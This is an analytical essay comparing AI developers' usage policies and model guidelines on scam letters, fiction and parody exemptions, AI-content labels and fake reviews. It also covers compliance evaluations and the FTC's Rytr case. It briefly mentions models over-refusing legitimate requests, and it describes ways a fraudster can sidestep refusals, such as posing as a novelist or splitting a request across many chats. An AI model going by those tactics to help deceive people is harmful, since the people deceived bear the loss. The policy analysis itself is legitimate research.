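The distinction between assertion and commissioned text is less clear when Claude speaks directly to the person being deceived. Suppose the fraudster connects Claude to the telephone number in his letter and tells it to play a bank employee. The victim who calls has not set up any role-play and believes what she hears. Claude's statements to her are much closer to sincere assertions, and she is now one of the people it must not deceive. Claude also may not deny being an AI to somebody who sincerely asks. Under the constitution, both the honesty rules and the harm test count against the telephone job, while only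 the harm test applies to the letter.

### What Google and Meta offer instead

Google's published policy guidelines for its Gemini app are much shorter than OpenAI's or Anthropic's document. They list kinds of output that the app should avoid, such as dangerous instructions, harassment and factual errors that could seriously damage someone's health, safety or finances. The guideline on factual errors seems to be about Gemini misinforming its own user, rather than writing a scam letter that would damage someone else's finances. The guidelines don't rank instructions as OpenAI's document does, or explain how to treat commissioned text as Anthropic's does. They imply that Gemini should refuse to give bomb-making instructions, but don't make clear whether it should put a real bank's name on a letter for a novel.

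Meta publishes even less guidance. Its internal content standards are known mainly through press reports. With Llama 4, Meta released a suggested system prompt that mostly concerns tone, and developers running the model can edit or delete it. Someone who wants to know how a Meta model will handle the novelist's request will learn more by trying it than by reading Meta's published documents, though the next model may respond differently.

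### The bank letter under both documents

Suppose a user types only "Write a realistic letter from a bank telling a customer that her account is frozen." Under OpenAI's document, the model first identifies the applicable instructions, here just this user-level request, and then checks whether a higher-ranking rule forbids the task. Writing such a letter is not in itself illegal, and nothing in the message suggests a crime. The request leaves out details, but OpenAI prefers that the model make a safe guess and state its assumptions rather than ask an unnecessary question. The model should therefore write the letter, most naturally from an invented bank and with a blank for the telephone number.

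Anthropic's constitution leads Claude to the same result by different reasoning. It suggests imagining the full range of people who might plausibly send a given message and asking which response would be best across all of them. People who ask for a bank letter might include novelists, teachers, staff trainers, learners of English and some fraudsters. Refusing everyone would inconvenience the honest majority and barely hinder the fraudsters, since anyone with a bank account can copy the style of a letter they have received.

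The novelist adds that the letter is for chapter nine of a thriller. This makes the harmless explanation more likely and clarifies what a good answer looks like. Because the letter now has a dramatic purpose, the model can add a reference number, a cold apology and a sentence that the widow will misread. Under both documents, the model should have helped even without this context, and the case for helping is now stronger.

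The result is less certain if the user names a real bank, which can be a sign of fraud, and neither document settles how the model should respond. A sensible response might use an invented name and mention that the user can change it, which would take a few seconds.

If the request includes a real customer's full name and address, a demand for a £240 release fee and a working payment link, OpenAI's assumption of good intent no longer helps much, because these details are evidence against it. The letter looks like part of a fraud, so the rules on lawbreaking apply, and it uses a private person's details. The model should decline to produce it, but could offer a version with an invented customer and no live link. That version would still suit a novel, which doesn't need a working link.

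Claude would probably decline as well. Few of the people who would plausibly send this message are novelists, and the harm would fall on a particular woman who has not consented and may never recover her money. Anthropic also says that Claude should be open about what it is declining and must not pass off a deliberately weak letter as its best work.

The only honest person who might send exactly that request is someone who works at the bank. Banks write to real customers about their debts and include payment links. If a bank has built the model into its own correspondence system, it will say so in its developer instructions, and the name and link become routine. That description makes the honest explanation more plausible but doesn't prove it, because a fraudster can also open a developer account and claim to be a bank. OpenAI acknowledges that in API applications the model cannot determine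 whether a separate end user exists.

### A purpose the model cannot check

The obvious objection to rules that depend on purpose is that a fraudster can also claim to be a novelist, and the model cannot check. If the claim makes the model more willing to help, he will make it, and the most convincing liars will get the most help. Asking him what the letter is for makes this worse, because he can tell from the question what kind of answer to give.

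In the first draft of its Model Spec, OpenAI said the model should refuse a request for shoplifting tips but answer a shop owner who asks which shoplifting methods to look out for. OpenAI conceded that a thief could pose as the shop owner, but said that preventing this would require withholding any knowledge that somebody might misuse. It classed the lie as misuse by a human, to be handled through its usage policies and action against the person's account.

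Anthropic replies that Claude is in effect choosing a policy for everyone who sends similar words, so it can pick the best response to the whole group without knowing whether this particular person is lying. On this reasoning, Claude should help with a plain bank letter even if some of the senders are crooks, but refuse a request with catastrophic potential even if only one sender in a million meant harm. The constitution also says that Claude is not the only safeguard against misuse.

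Details in the request also provide some evidence. If a detail doesn't fit the stated purpose, such as a working payment link in a letter for a novel, the model can respond to the mismatch without deciding whether the person is honest.

These replies convincingly defend helping the novelist, but they show less convincingly that refusing the fraudster achieves much. He can claim to be writing a thriller, request a version without the real name and link, and add them himself. Software for personalised mailings has existed for decades, so he doesn't need AI to personalise five hundred letters. The refusal is still worth having because it causes honest people almost no inconvenience. It also matters more when the model would be sending the letters or answering the victims' calls, because the fraudster can't quickly do that work himself.

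OpenAI does not want the model to investigate users. The October 2025 version of its Model Spec says the model must not act as "an enforcer of laws or morality", which rules out reporting a suspicious user on its own initiative. OpenAI relies on automated monitoring and human review for enforcement.

### How closely models follow the texts

In March 2026, OpenAI released its own test of whether models follow its Model Spec (Guo and Wolfe, 2026, *Introducing Model Spec Evals*). The test consists of 596 short conversations covering 225 clauses of the Spec. Researchers wrote the conversations with help from models such as GPT-5, and at least one researcher reviewed each one. Each conversation comes with a short note on what would count as compliance.

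An automated grader, GPT-5 Thinking, scores the model's response from 1 to 7 based on the Spec, the conversation and the note. It does this five times, and the median is the final score. A response needs a 6 or a 7 to pass, so one rated fairly good can still fail.

| Model | Responses that complied with the Spec |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| OpenAI o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
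| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

The improvement since GPT-4o is large, though some of it is expected because OpenAI changed the Spec after training the older models. The two-point difference between GPT-5 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Thinking means very little, because with 596 prompts, chance alone could shift a score of 87% by nearly three points in either direction. The top-scoring model is also the grader, which is a slight concern. The researchers checked the compliance notes against human judgements of sample responses, which guards against badly written notes but doesn't rule out a grader that favours its own style.

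Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because the scores don't reflect each clause's importance or how often it comes up in real use. They suggest comparing models within each section of the Spec. In almost every top-level section, GPT-5 Thinking scored highest and GPT-4o lowest, with a gap of at least ten points. They report improvements in minimising prohibited content, handling risky situations and honesty. But the test averages fewer than three prompts per clause, so it provides little evidence about any single rule, such as the one on illicit behaviour.

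The prompts are also everyday requests, and they deliberately leave out tricks such as a fraudster posing as a novelist. The scores are therefore better evidence of whether a real novelist would get a letter than of how well a bank is protected from scams.

*SpecEval*, an independent study from September 2025, had already examined the same question across six developers. It audited 16 models by generating prompts from individual statements in the developers' guidelines and using models as judges. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 84% on the version of Anthropic's constitution then in use, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 averaged 79%. The five-point gap is weak evidence that Anthropic trains its models better, because a company can also score well by publishing principles that are easy to follow.

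The differences between topics are more informative. GPT-4.1 scored lower on avoiding political manipulation, the rule closest to influence operations. OpenAI's models tended to do better at avoiding judgemental refusals and at presenting varied political opinions. These results suggest that in 2025 OpenAI's models were somewhat more likely to help with a request they should have declined, and Anthropic's were somewhat more likely to lecture a person whose request was legitimate. This reading is tentative because political manipulation is only one of the rules that can call for a refusal.

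An overall adherence score doesn't separate these two kinds of mistake. Refusing the novelist and giving the fraudster his payment link each count as one failed prompt, so a developer could reduce one kind of error by increasing the other and end up with the same score. To measure how often models wrongly refuse people like the novelist, a test would need to include many harmless requests for realistic documents and count those refusals separately.

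Both sets of results are also outdated as a guide to current products. OpenAI had retired GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 from ChatGPT by February 2026, and by November it was offering developers GPT-6.2 Astra. The March test predates the October rewrite of the Spec.

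## When a clearly fictional version is permitted

Even if a model writes the bank letter, the novelist still has to check that the usage policy lets her put it in a book. Developers permit fiction in three ways. An express exemption excludes fiction from a prohibition by name. An intent condition limits a prohibition to users who mean to deceive, so honest fiction is never banned. With discretion, the developer keeps the ban but may choose to waive it.

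| Text | How it makes room for fiction | What a writer cannot be sure of |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, rule on impersonation in the disinformation section | Express exemption | Whether the exemption extends to any other rule |
| Anthropic, section on deceptive campaigns | Intent condition | How Anthropic will judge her intent |
| Google, section on misleading activities | Intent conditions | How Google will judge her intent |
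| Google, whole policy | Discretion | Whether Google will use it, and how to ask |
| OpenAI, whole policy | Nothing express, so permission depends on inference | Whether "impersonation" includes harmless imitation |
| Meta, Llama 3 and Llama 4 policies | Intent condition in a heading | Whether the heading limits every item below it |

### Anthropic's exemption belongs to one rule

Anthropic's rule against impersonation and fake personas, in the section on disinformation, ends with "This does not prohibit clearly disclosed parody, satire, or fiction." "This" most naturally refers to that rule alone. When Anthropic exempts something from a whole section, it writes "This section does not prohibit", as it does for authorised security research and for tracking that people have agreed to.

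A comic monologue in the voice of a real bank's chief executive, headed "parody", is therefore exempt. The exemption doesn't cover a short story about him told in the third person, because the story doesn't impersonate him. But the story could still fall under another rule in the same section, on "deceptive or misleading information about a group, entity, or person". The writer would have to argue that a story plainly marked as invented misleads nobody. That argument should succeed, but it depends on the meaning of "misleading".

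The exemption in one of Anthropic's rules is weak evidence that it meant to allow none elsewhere. Lawyers often draw that inference from an exemption, but most of Anthropic's other rules on deception already require somebody to be misled. For instance, the section on deceptive campaigns repeats the ban on impersonation without mentioning parody, but applies it only to people who act "in order to mislead".

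Anthropic's election rules are less clear. They prohibit content that falsely appears to come from a real candidate or news outlet, "including fabricated statements, endorsements, or synthetic media not disclosed as synthetic". If "not disclosed as synthetic" applies to the whole list, a satirist may publish an invented speech as long as she labels it. If it applies only to synthetic media, a label doesn't automatically make a written speech permissible, and she has to show that it doesn't "falsely appear" to be the candidate's. The safest course is to say both that the piece is satire and that AI made it.

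Some of Anthropic's bans also cover fiction. Its ban on sexualising minors applies "including in fictional settings", and its ban on sexually explicit content has no exception for novels.

### Google's conditions and its discretion

Google's impersonation clause prohibits only imitation that is both undisclosed and meant to deceive, so either a label or an honest purpose is enough to comply. A writer who accidentally confuses readers can point to her purpose. A label protects a writer even if her motives look doubtful, and it is much easier to prove than purpose.

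Google says at the end of the policy that it "may make exceptions" for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons, or where substantial public benefits outweigh the harms. The novelist hardly needs an exception for her letter, since she doesn't intend to deceive anyone. Exceptions matter more for clauses that apply regardless of intent, such as the one on content that facilitates phishing. A company's security team that writes a fake bank letter to test its own staff arguably breaches that clause, and would want Google to treat the exercise as educational.

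But "may" doesn't commit Google to granting an exception, and the policy doesn't explain how to request one or who decides. Li noted in *Google simplifies Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, a report for the technology site 9to5Google, that Google gave no further detail. The security team might not find out that it had no exception until Google took action against it.

Google describes the exceptions differently in its announcement, *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, where it lists "educational, artistic, journalistic or academic use cases". A reporter who recreates a scam letter to warn readers fits that list, but the word "journalistic" does not appear in the policy. She would have to rely on "documentary" or on the benefit to the public, which is probably enough. Google also says there that it was not changing how it enforced its rules, which suggests that its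 reviewers already made such exceptions before the company wrote them down.

### What OpenAI and Meta leave to inference

OpenAI used to expressly permit clearly labelled simulations of real people. Its 2023 policy required products that simulated another person to have that person's explicit consent or a clear label reading "simulated" or "parody", but exempted chatbots that depicted historical public figures. A developer who built a properly labelled chatbot mocking a living prime minister could cite that rule.

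OpenAI's current policy never mentions fiction, parody or satire. Apart from the introductory wording about deceiving people, the best support for a writer is the likeness rule, which prohibits only uses that "could confuse authenticity". This condition depends on the likely effect on viewers, not on the user's aim, so a film-maker who doesn't mean to deceive anyone can still breach it with a convincing fake of an actor who hasn't consented. A clear label probably keeps the clip outside the rule, at least while the label stays on it.

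OpenAI's introduction also mentions users' "intellectual freedom to explore, debate, and create with AI." This is some evidence of how the company wants its list to be read, but it doesn't override any item on the list. The case-by-case exceptions don't help an individual novelist, because OpenAI grants them to specific partners after reviewing their safeguards and may require written terms.

Some of OpenAI's rules for particular products are stricter. An August 2025 version of OpenAI's *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* told users not to edit images of any real individual without explicit consent, and that sentence made no exception for parody. Whether this guidance still applies is unconfirmed. OpenAI's *Service terms* require customers who use Prompt-to-Voice, which creates synthetic voices from written descriptions, to clearly disclose that the speech is AI-generated.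 A radio dramatist who uses it must make that disclosure even though her listeners know the play is fiction.

Meta's policies for Llama 3 and Llama 4 don't mention fiction. Both list disinformation, impersonation and fake reviews under the heading "Intentionally deceive or mislead others". Read literally, the heading covers only intentional deception, so an openly fictional version of these items would not be prohibited. But the list also includes spam, which can be truthful, so Meta may have meant to ban every item whether or not it deceives anyone. Impersonation is prohibited only when it is done "without consent, authorization, or legal right". A parodist may have such a right where the law protects parody, although Meta doesn't define the phrase.

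Meta's terms for its hosted models, as archived by ConductAtlas, make developers responsible for any labelling or provenance marking that the law requires. They refer to a separate acceptable use policy, whose treatment of fiction is unconfirmed. In 2026, Meta also cut the list of prohibited activities in its terms for the AI features in its apps from fourteen to eight, according to Somantix Ledger's *Meta Adjusts Global AI Terms*. The six deletions concerned matters such as facial recognition and predictive policing, so they did not affect invented stories or letters.

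Meta's open-weight model Muse Glimmer is the most permissive case. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) reports that Meta released it under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that doesn't restrict what people write with the software. Neither a novelist nor a fraudster needs an exemption from that licence, so the limits on the fraudster come from the law.

### Meta's internal rule on false statements

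In August 2025 Reuters disclosed an internal Meta document called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". According to Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, which carries the Reuters report, the document ran to more than 200 pages and defined what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training Meta's chatbots. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved it, and Meta confirmed that it was authentic.

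The standards allowed Meta AI to create false content as long as it explicitly acknowledged that the content was untrue. In the example Reuters printed, the chatbot could, with a disclaimer, write an article alleging that a living British royal had chlamydia, a claim the document called "verifiably false".

Meta had no comment on that example. After Reuters asked about the document, the company removed passages that allowed romantic roleplay with children. Spokesman Andy Stone said Meta had not revised other passages Reuters had flagged, and the company declined to provide the updated version. Whether the rule on disclaimers still applies is unconfirmed.

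The rule is a poor model for the other developers. The user who asked for the article already knows it's false, and he can delete the disclaimer in seconds, before the article reaches the readers who need the warning. The allegation would also have come from Meta's own chatbot. Evelyn Douek, who studies how platforms regulate speech at Stanford Law School, told Reuters that producing troubling material differs from letting a user post it.

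A disclaimer also does little to prevent harm that doesn't depend on people believing the content. Meta seems to have recognised this elsewhere in the same document, where a disclaimer was not enough to permit sexualised images of Taylor Swift. The chatbot was to reject two such requests and could answer a third with a picture of the singer holding an enormous fish. An article about a named person's sexual health can humiliate them much as a sexualised image can, even if every reader knows it is invented.

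None of the published policies clearly permits the royal article. Anthropic's exemption doesn't apply because the article doesn't impersonate anyone. Anthropic also separately prohibits humiliating individuals. OpenAI bans harassment and defamation, and Google bans harassment and insults. Meta prohibits using Llama for defamatory content, so a user who generated the article with a downloaded model might have broken Meta's rules, even though Meta allowed its own chatbot to do the same thing.

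### What makes a disclosure clear

Anthropic requires fiction to be "clearly disclosed" and Google refers to "explicit disclosure", but neither company specifies the wording, size or position of a label. Anthropic is more precise about chatbots that talk to the public, which must tell people that they are dealing with an AI at the start of each session or in the product's interface. By analogy, a notice that a text is fictional can appear outside the text if readers see it before they read the text. The word "novel" on a cover would be enough for an invented letter on page ninety, but a note in the acknowledgements at the back would not.

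Meta adopted a more detailed test for Facebook and Instagram on 2 December 2026. Engadget's *Meta will start penalizing accounts that don't label 'realistic' AI content* reports that creators must now label anything made with AI that people could "reasonably mistake" for a genuine photograph or recording. If a required label is missing, Meta won't recommend the post to people who don't already follow the account, and repeated failures can lead to account restrictions. The rule covers realistic images and sound, so the novelist could post the text of her letter without a label but would need one for a photorealistic AI image of the letter on a doormat.

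Harrison Dupré (2026) explains in *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* that both networks still allow realistic fakes if users label them. Cartoons and other stylised material need no label, according to Yeni Şafak's *Instagram to stop recommending unlabeled realistic AI-generated posts*, presumably because their form already shows that they aren't recordings. According to the same report, a label doesn't in itself reduce a post's visibility, so honest creators have one less reason to leave it off.

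These labels disclose how content was made, not whether it is true. A charity can illustrate a truthful appeal with an AI-generated picture, for example. Anthropic's exemption covers content disclosed as parody, satire or fiction, so the tag "AI content" probably doesn't satisfy it. On Instagram, a caption that reads "satire" doesn't disclose that a video was made with AI, so a satirist who posts a realistic AI-generated clip there should include both labels.

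Where a label appears also matters. Engadget describes Meta's earlier labels as easy to ignore and inconsistently applied, and notes that one of them, "AI info", will stay behind a menu. A viewer who has to open a menu to learn that a video is artificial has probably already formed an opinion of it.

A label can also be lost when someone crops a caption out of an image or copies the text of a letter without its heading. A label that a platform displays beside a post isn't saved with the picture, so it doesn't appear when a user posts the saved picture elsewhere. Instagram also looks for signals embedded in files, but a screenshot usually creates a new file without them.

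None of the four developers states whether the original writer is responsible when a stranger removes her label. The phrase "clearly disclosed" in Anthropic's exemption most naturally describes how she published the piece, so the exemption should still cover her. If the stranger never used Claude, Anthropic's policy doesn't bind him. Meta forbids its API customers from removing or obscuring notices in its services, but that contract doesn't bind a stranger who only has a screenshot.

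### Do labels change what people believe?

Survey experiments have found that labels change some judgements but not others. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), researchers showed 1,601 Americans AI-generated messages about public policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student-athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and gave the rest no label. The messages were about equally persuasive in all three groups, with no significant difference.

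The group without a label saw roughly what a reader sees after someone crops the label off. Losing the label made little difference in that experiment, but only because the label itself had little effect.

*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports an experiment that varied several features of texts at once in a large, nationally representative sample of British adults. Participants rated texts as less accurate when a label attributed them to AI, but the label had limited effects on the other three outcomes measured. Whether the text was one-sided or balanced made no significant difference.

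The two studies measured different things, so their results don't conflict. A reader can doubt some of the facts in a message and still find the argument convincing. The British study also found that the label reduced perceived accuracy less when the researchers had first drawn people's attention to the use of AI in writing. If that holds outside a survey, labels may have less effect as people get used to AI-written text.

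Evidence on images is similarly mixed. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a user study of labels on images, reviews earlier experiments, including one that compared ten label designs. All ten led participants to believe that AI had generated or edited the content, but trust in the label varied with its design, and the labels did not change how much people engaged with the posts. In another experiment, labels generally reduced belief in AI-generated images. Every image in that experiment was AI-made and misleading, so it didn't test how labels affect responses to harmless pictures or to misleading photographs taken by people.

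A label's wording also affects what viewers think of the person who posted the image. Participants in earlier work understood "AI Generated" to describe how the content was made, but took "Deepfake" and "Manipulated" to mean that it was intentionally misleading. A satirist who uses "Manipulated" to be candid may therefore seem to be admitting an intent to deceive.

These experiments tested labels about AI authorship, but a label that reads "this letter is fictional" is much more direct. Readers who believe it have no reason to call the phone number in the letter, whereas readers who believe that AI wrote a policy argument may still agree with it. Fiction labels are therefore likely to work better than the persuasion results suggest, though that is a guess. The experiments also can't show how many labels remain after content is copied and reposted, because the researchers controlled what each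 participant saw.

### How much weight a label can bear

The main argument for labels is that other people can check them. A developer can see whether a novelist's page is headed "fiction", even though it can't see her intentions. Labels also take little effort to add, and they let the developer permit parody and satire without asking each writer to justify herself. However, a label in the chat shows very little about what will happen later, because a fraudster can ask for a labelled letter and delete the label before posting it. A label on the published version is much better evidence, because a fraudster can't keep one there without warning his victims.

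The persuasion study supports a different objection, that people read labels but react as they would have without them. This is a serious problem for political messages, since an invented resident's objection to a bus lane might influence readers even if they know AI wrote it. It is less serious for documents and reviews, which have much of their effect because people believe they are genuine.

Platform-wide labelling could also make unlabelled fakes more believable. If Instagram's users come to expect a label on everything artificial, they may assume that a realistic video without one is real. Meta concedes that some creators don't disclose their use of AI and that its detection misses some content, so that assumption would sometimes be wrong. Better detection would reduce this problem but not remove it. A novelist who labels her own letter adds little to the problem, because people don't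 expect every letter to have a label.

The objection that labels can be removed is harder to answer. The writer who added the label still acted in good faith, and the person who removed it takes the blame, but that doesn't protect a pensioner who receives the cropped letter and pays. The best remedy is to put the signs of fiction in the part that people will copy. If the letter names an invented bank in its body as well as at the top, cropping it won't make it look like a message from a real bank. Using a telephone number that doesn't connect removes most of what a fraudster could still use. These changes protect strangers who will never see the novel's cover, without making the letter less convincing in the novel.

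## Fake reviews and testimonials

Labeling an invented bank letter as fictional can make it harmless, but people who want fake reviews leave the label off because shoppers have no reason to trust a customer they know is invented. A developer therefore has to judge from the request whether someone plans to post the text as a real customer's experience.

The wording of a review does little to show whether it is fake. A customer could truthfully write "Arrived on time, very comfortable, and my back feels better", and a mattress seller could make up the same sentence. A fraudulent bank letter usually needs a telephone number or payment link, which can reveal the fraud, but a fake review needs neither. It also does no harm until somebody posts it in the name of a customer who doesn't exist or never slept on the mattress. The rest of the request is better evidence, especially whether the user describes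 a real experience and how many reviews they want.

### How each developer words its rule

| Developer | Text | Words that cover fake reviews | Mentions reviews? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2023 | "deceptive or misleading comments or reviews" | Yes |
| Anthropic | 2024 | "deceptive or misleading digital content such as fake reviews" | Yes |
| Anthropic | November 2026 | Ban on misleading people about who is speaking or how widely a view is held | Yes, as an example |
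| OpenAI | January 2024 | "false online engagement (e.g., comments, reviews)" | Yes |
| OpenAI | October 2025 and November 2026 | "deceit, fraud, scams, spam, or impersonation" | No |
| Google | December 2024 | "Frauds, scams, or other deceptive actions" | No |
| Meta, Llama | Llama 2 to Llama 4 | "false online engagement, including fake reviews" | Yes |
| Meta, API | August 2026 | Unconfirmed; the terms refer to a separate acceptable use policy | Unconfirmed |

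Anthropic's rule on reviews probably stayed in the fraud section in 2025, since the company, when it announced the 2026 rewrite, still counted fraud among the sections its deception rules were scattered across.

Anthropic's 2026 wording is about who is speaking or how widely a view is held, so it no longer covers every deceptive review. If a woman bought a kettle and falsely wrote, under her own name, that it caught fire, she would have broken Anthropic's 2023 rule on reviews. She probably wouldn't break the current rule, because she isn't pretending to be anyone else, but she would break Anthropic's ban on misleading information about a person or entity.

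OpenAI's policies used to mention reviews explicitly but no longer do. Its help article *Political Campaigning Restrictions* lists "fake testimonials" and fake comments, but only as examples of prohibited campaign material. For fake customer testimonials about products, users therefore have to rely on the general ban on deceit.

Meta's *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy* prohibits "generating or facilitating" fake reviews, and Meta kept this wording through Llama 4. Because the clause covers "facilitating", a programmer who builds an app that invents reviews for shop owners may break it even if she never posts one. A seller who switches from Llama 4 to Muse Glimmer no longer seems bound by the clause, because Meta's *Muse Glimmer Model Card* (2026) lists the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, but consumer law still applies to him.

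None of these texts defines a fake review. A baker's sister might sincerely praise his bread in a review without mentioning that they are related. She is a real person who has eaten the bread, but readers would probably want to know about the connection. Anthropic prohibits concealing who sponsored a message meant to influence public opinion, but that rule may not cover a favour for a brother. Google and OpenAI would have to decide whether her silence amounts to deception.

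### Five requests

In the easiest case, a customer types in her notes on a mattress (arrived two days late, comfortable, sags at one edge) and asks for a paragraph to post. No policy's rule against fake reviews covers this, because the experience is her own. The main risk is that the model adds or omits details. If it writes that she has had back pain for years, or drops the sagging edge to make the paragraph tidier, she may post a false review without noticing. A good draft keeps to her notes and leaves a blank where a detail is missing.

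Two other rules could still affect her. Meta prohibits Llama users from representing the model's output as human-generated. She probably wouldn't break that rule by posting the paragraph without comment, but she would by ticking a box that reads "I wrote this myself". Anthropic prohibits using Claude to evade other platforms' terms, so if a review site bans AI-written text, she could break Anthropic's rule by posting there, even though every word of her review is true.

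A web designer might ask a model for three testimonials to fill a page before her client's shop has any customers. This misleads nobody if only the designer and the client, who both know the testimonials are invented, see them. But the site could go live with the testimonials still on it. The model can reduce that risk by writing placeholder text of the right length that nobody would mistake for a real testimonial, such as "A customer describes the delivery here", signed "Customer name". The designer's explanation is weaker if she insists on a glowing paragraph from "Margaret, Leeds" for a shop that has traded for years, because the shop could ask its real customers for testimonials.

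The third request looks worse than it is. A researcher wants 500 fake hotel reviews, each labelled as fake, to train a program that detects them. The number would be suspicious in most requests, but here the labels are likely to stay attached, because the detector needs them to learn. Her difficulty is with the rules on training other models, which differ a good deal:

- Anthropic prohibits using Claude's outputs to train an AI model without prior authorisation. Its examples concern copying Claude, but a detector is an AI model too, so on a literal reading she needs permission.
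- OpenAI restricts only training for models intended as alternatives to its own models or services. A detector of hotel reviews is unlikely to be one.
- Meta's API terms, as ConductAtlas records them, prohibit training models or products that compete with Meta's.
- For downloaded models, Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* explains that the Llama 2 and Llama 3 licences restrict using outputs to train any other AI model. From Llama 3.1 onwards Meta allows it with attribution.

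If Anthropic doesn't give permission, the researcher could train her detector on reviews from another source and use Claude's only to test it. The Anthropic clause mentions training but not testing, and Meta's API terms expressly allow people to use outputs to evaluate their own systems.

The novelist's version is simpler. In her thriller, the widow chooses a locksmith because of five glowing reviews, all of which the villain wrote. Reviews of an invented locksmith in a novel don't mislead anyone about who wrote them, so the novelist doesn't need an exemption for fiction. She should avoid using a real locksmith's name, particularly if a review accuses him of theft, since OpenAI and Meta both prohibit defamation.

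The fifth user asks for fifty reviews of a real bed shop, written in different moods, as if by people of different ages, with a few spelling mistakes. The variety shows that the user wants one writer to look like fifty customers, since a website mock-up can repeat the same paragraph and a novel rarely needs fifty reviews. Posting them would break all four developers' rules, except perhaps where the seller uses a model released without such rules. Anthropic's wording fits best because the reviews mislead shoppers about both who wrote them and how many people agree.

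The model should decline to write the fifty reviews, but it could offer to write a message inviting real customers to leave their own. If a programmer honestly needs fifty reviews to test how the shop's website sorts them, reviews of an invented shop, marked as test data, would work just as well.

A dishonest seller can get around such a refusal by asking for one review in each of fifty separate chats. Each request looks minor, and the model may have no record of the others. The developer can look for the pattern across the seller's account and enforce its usage policy even if the model missed the abuse. Anthropic also prohibits using several accounts to send similar requests that break its rules.

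### How common are AI-written reviews?

How often current chatbots write fake reviews on request is unconfirmed. OpenAI's published test of its own models has too few prompts per rule to establish the rate. A useful test would pair each request for praise from an invented customer with a similar request based on a real customer's notes, to detect wrongful refusals too.

AI-written reviews on real platforms are difficult to count because detectors make mistakes, and those mistakes matter more when people wrote most of the reviews. Suppose a site has 10,000 reviews, 300 of them written by AI. A detector that catches 90% of the AI-written reviews and wrongly flags 2% of the others will flag 270 AI-written reviews and 194 human ones. The total of 464 is about 55% higher than the true number of AI-written reviews, and people wrote 42% of the flagged reviews. A measured share of AI-written reviews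 therefore means little without the detector's error rates.

Even a perfect detector of AI writing could not show how many reviews are fake, because a real customer might use a chatbot to tidy up her notes and a seller might type his own praise. To tell whether a review is fake, an investigator needs other evidence, such as purchase records.

A company that sells an AI writing tool can use its own records, rather than a detector, to count what the tool produced. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, relied on such records in a case against Rytr, which sells an AI writing service. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells' analysis, *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr order for burdening AI innovation*, the complaint alleged that some subscribers had generated tens of thousands of reviews, sometimes in a single month. The records are strong evidence of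 heavy use, but they don't show how many of the reviews were posted.

### The case against Rytr

In August 2024 the FTC adopted a rule that bans businesses from creating, selling or buying reviews by people who don't exist or never used the product, including reviews written by AI. A month later the FTC brought its complaint against Rytr under an older law, section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". JD Supra's *FTC Reopens and Vacates Prior Order Against AI Writing Tool Provider* points out that Rytr had not posted any reviews itself. The case was about whether a company could break the law by supplying a tool that others might use to deceive shoppers.

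The FTC argued that Rytr had given its subscribers the means to deceive consumers. It also argued that the service was unfair in itself, because it could produce large numbers of reviews without regard for accuracy and had little or no legitimate use. Rytr settled without admitting liability, and in December 2024 the FTC approved an order restricting what Rytr could sell. Commissioners Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak dissented.

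Accounts of that order differ on what it banned. JD Supra describes a ban on any AI product "capable of generating" reviews, which would have covered almost any chatbot. According to the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, the ban applied to services dedicated to writing reviews or promoted for that purpose. The FTC's description is more reliable, and it means Rytr could have kept selling a general writing assistant.

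The FTC, by then chaired by Ferguson, set the order aside on 22 December 2025. Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* calls this the agency's first action to carry out the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, under which the agency had to review earlier orders that might unduly burden AI innovation. The FTC relied on the facts in the original complaint, so the reversal reflects a different reading of the law and a different policy.

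When the FTC set the order aside, it described three situations in which a supplier can be liable for its customers' deception, and found that the complaint matched none of them. A supplier can be liable for providing marketing material that is already deceptive, but the complaint didn't allege that Rytr had created any. It can be liable for an inherently deceptive product, but Rytr's service could also produce an editable first draft of an honest review. It can also be liable if it knows, or has reason to know, that a customer will use the product to break the law. The complaint cited subscribers who had generated hundreds or thousands of reviews, but didn't allege that Rytr knew of any deception or that anyone had published the reviews.

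The unfairness argument failed for similar reasons. A practice is legally unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid, and its benefits don't outweigh that injury. The FTC found that the complaint had neither adequately shown likely injury nor given evidence for dismissing the tool's benefits.

### Is the tool at fault?

Ferguson argued in his dissent that the case against Rytr would apply equally to anyone who makes "pencils, paper, printers", or any other tool that someone might use for a false advertisement. This is a good argument against holding the maker of a general chatbot responsible for every fake review. Nearly everything a chatbot writes is unrelated to reviews, and the company can't know which of the reviews the chatbot writes are honest.

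The comparison works less well for a tool dedicated to reviews, because a pencil doesn't supply the details of a customer's experience. The complaint described a service that produced detailed, genuine-sounding reviews with little effort from the user. If the user didn't provide those details, the tool must have made them up. Calling the result a first draft answers this objection only if a real customer then corrects it.

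The usage records were the strongest part of the case. Nobody buys and tries ten thousand products in a month, so a subscriber who generates that many reviews is not writing about their own purchases. A marketing agency might be preparing drafts for its clients' customers, but Rytr could at least have asked. The FTC rejected this part of the complaint because of what it failed to allege. Under the FTC's own account of the law, the company could still be liable if investigators traced generated reviews to live product pages and showed that it had reason to know about them.

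The reversal also doesn't protect people who post fake reviews. The FTC wrote that it would continue to hold people accountable when they use AI to deceive consumers.

Developers can impose stricter limits by contract than the FTC now applies under section 5. For example, Anthropic's ban on building tools for deceptive campaigns applies even if no one has yet used them to post a fake review. Whether a review-writing app built on Claude complies therefore depends largely on its design. An app that asks customers for an order number and their own notes is plainly meant for honest reviews, but it is much harder to find an honest purpose for one that asks only for a product name, a star rating and the number of reviews wanted.

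## Impersonating real people and organisations

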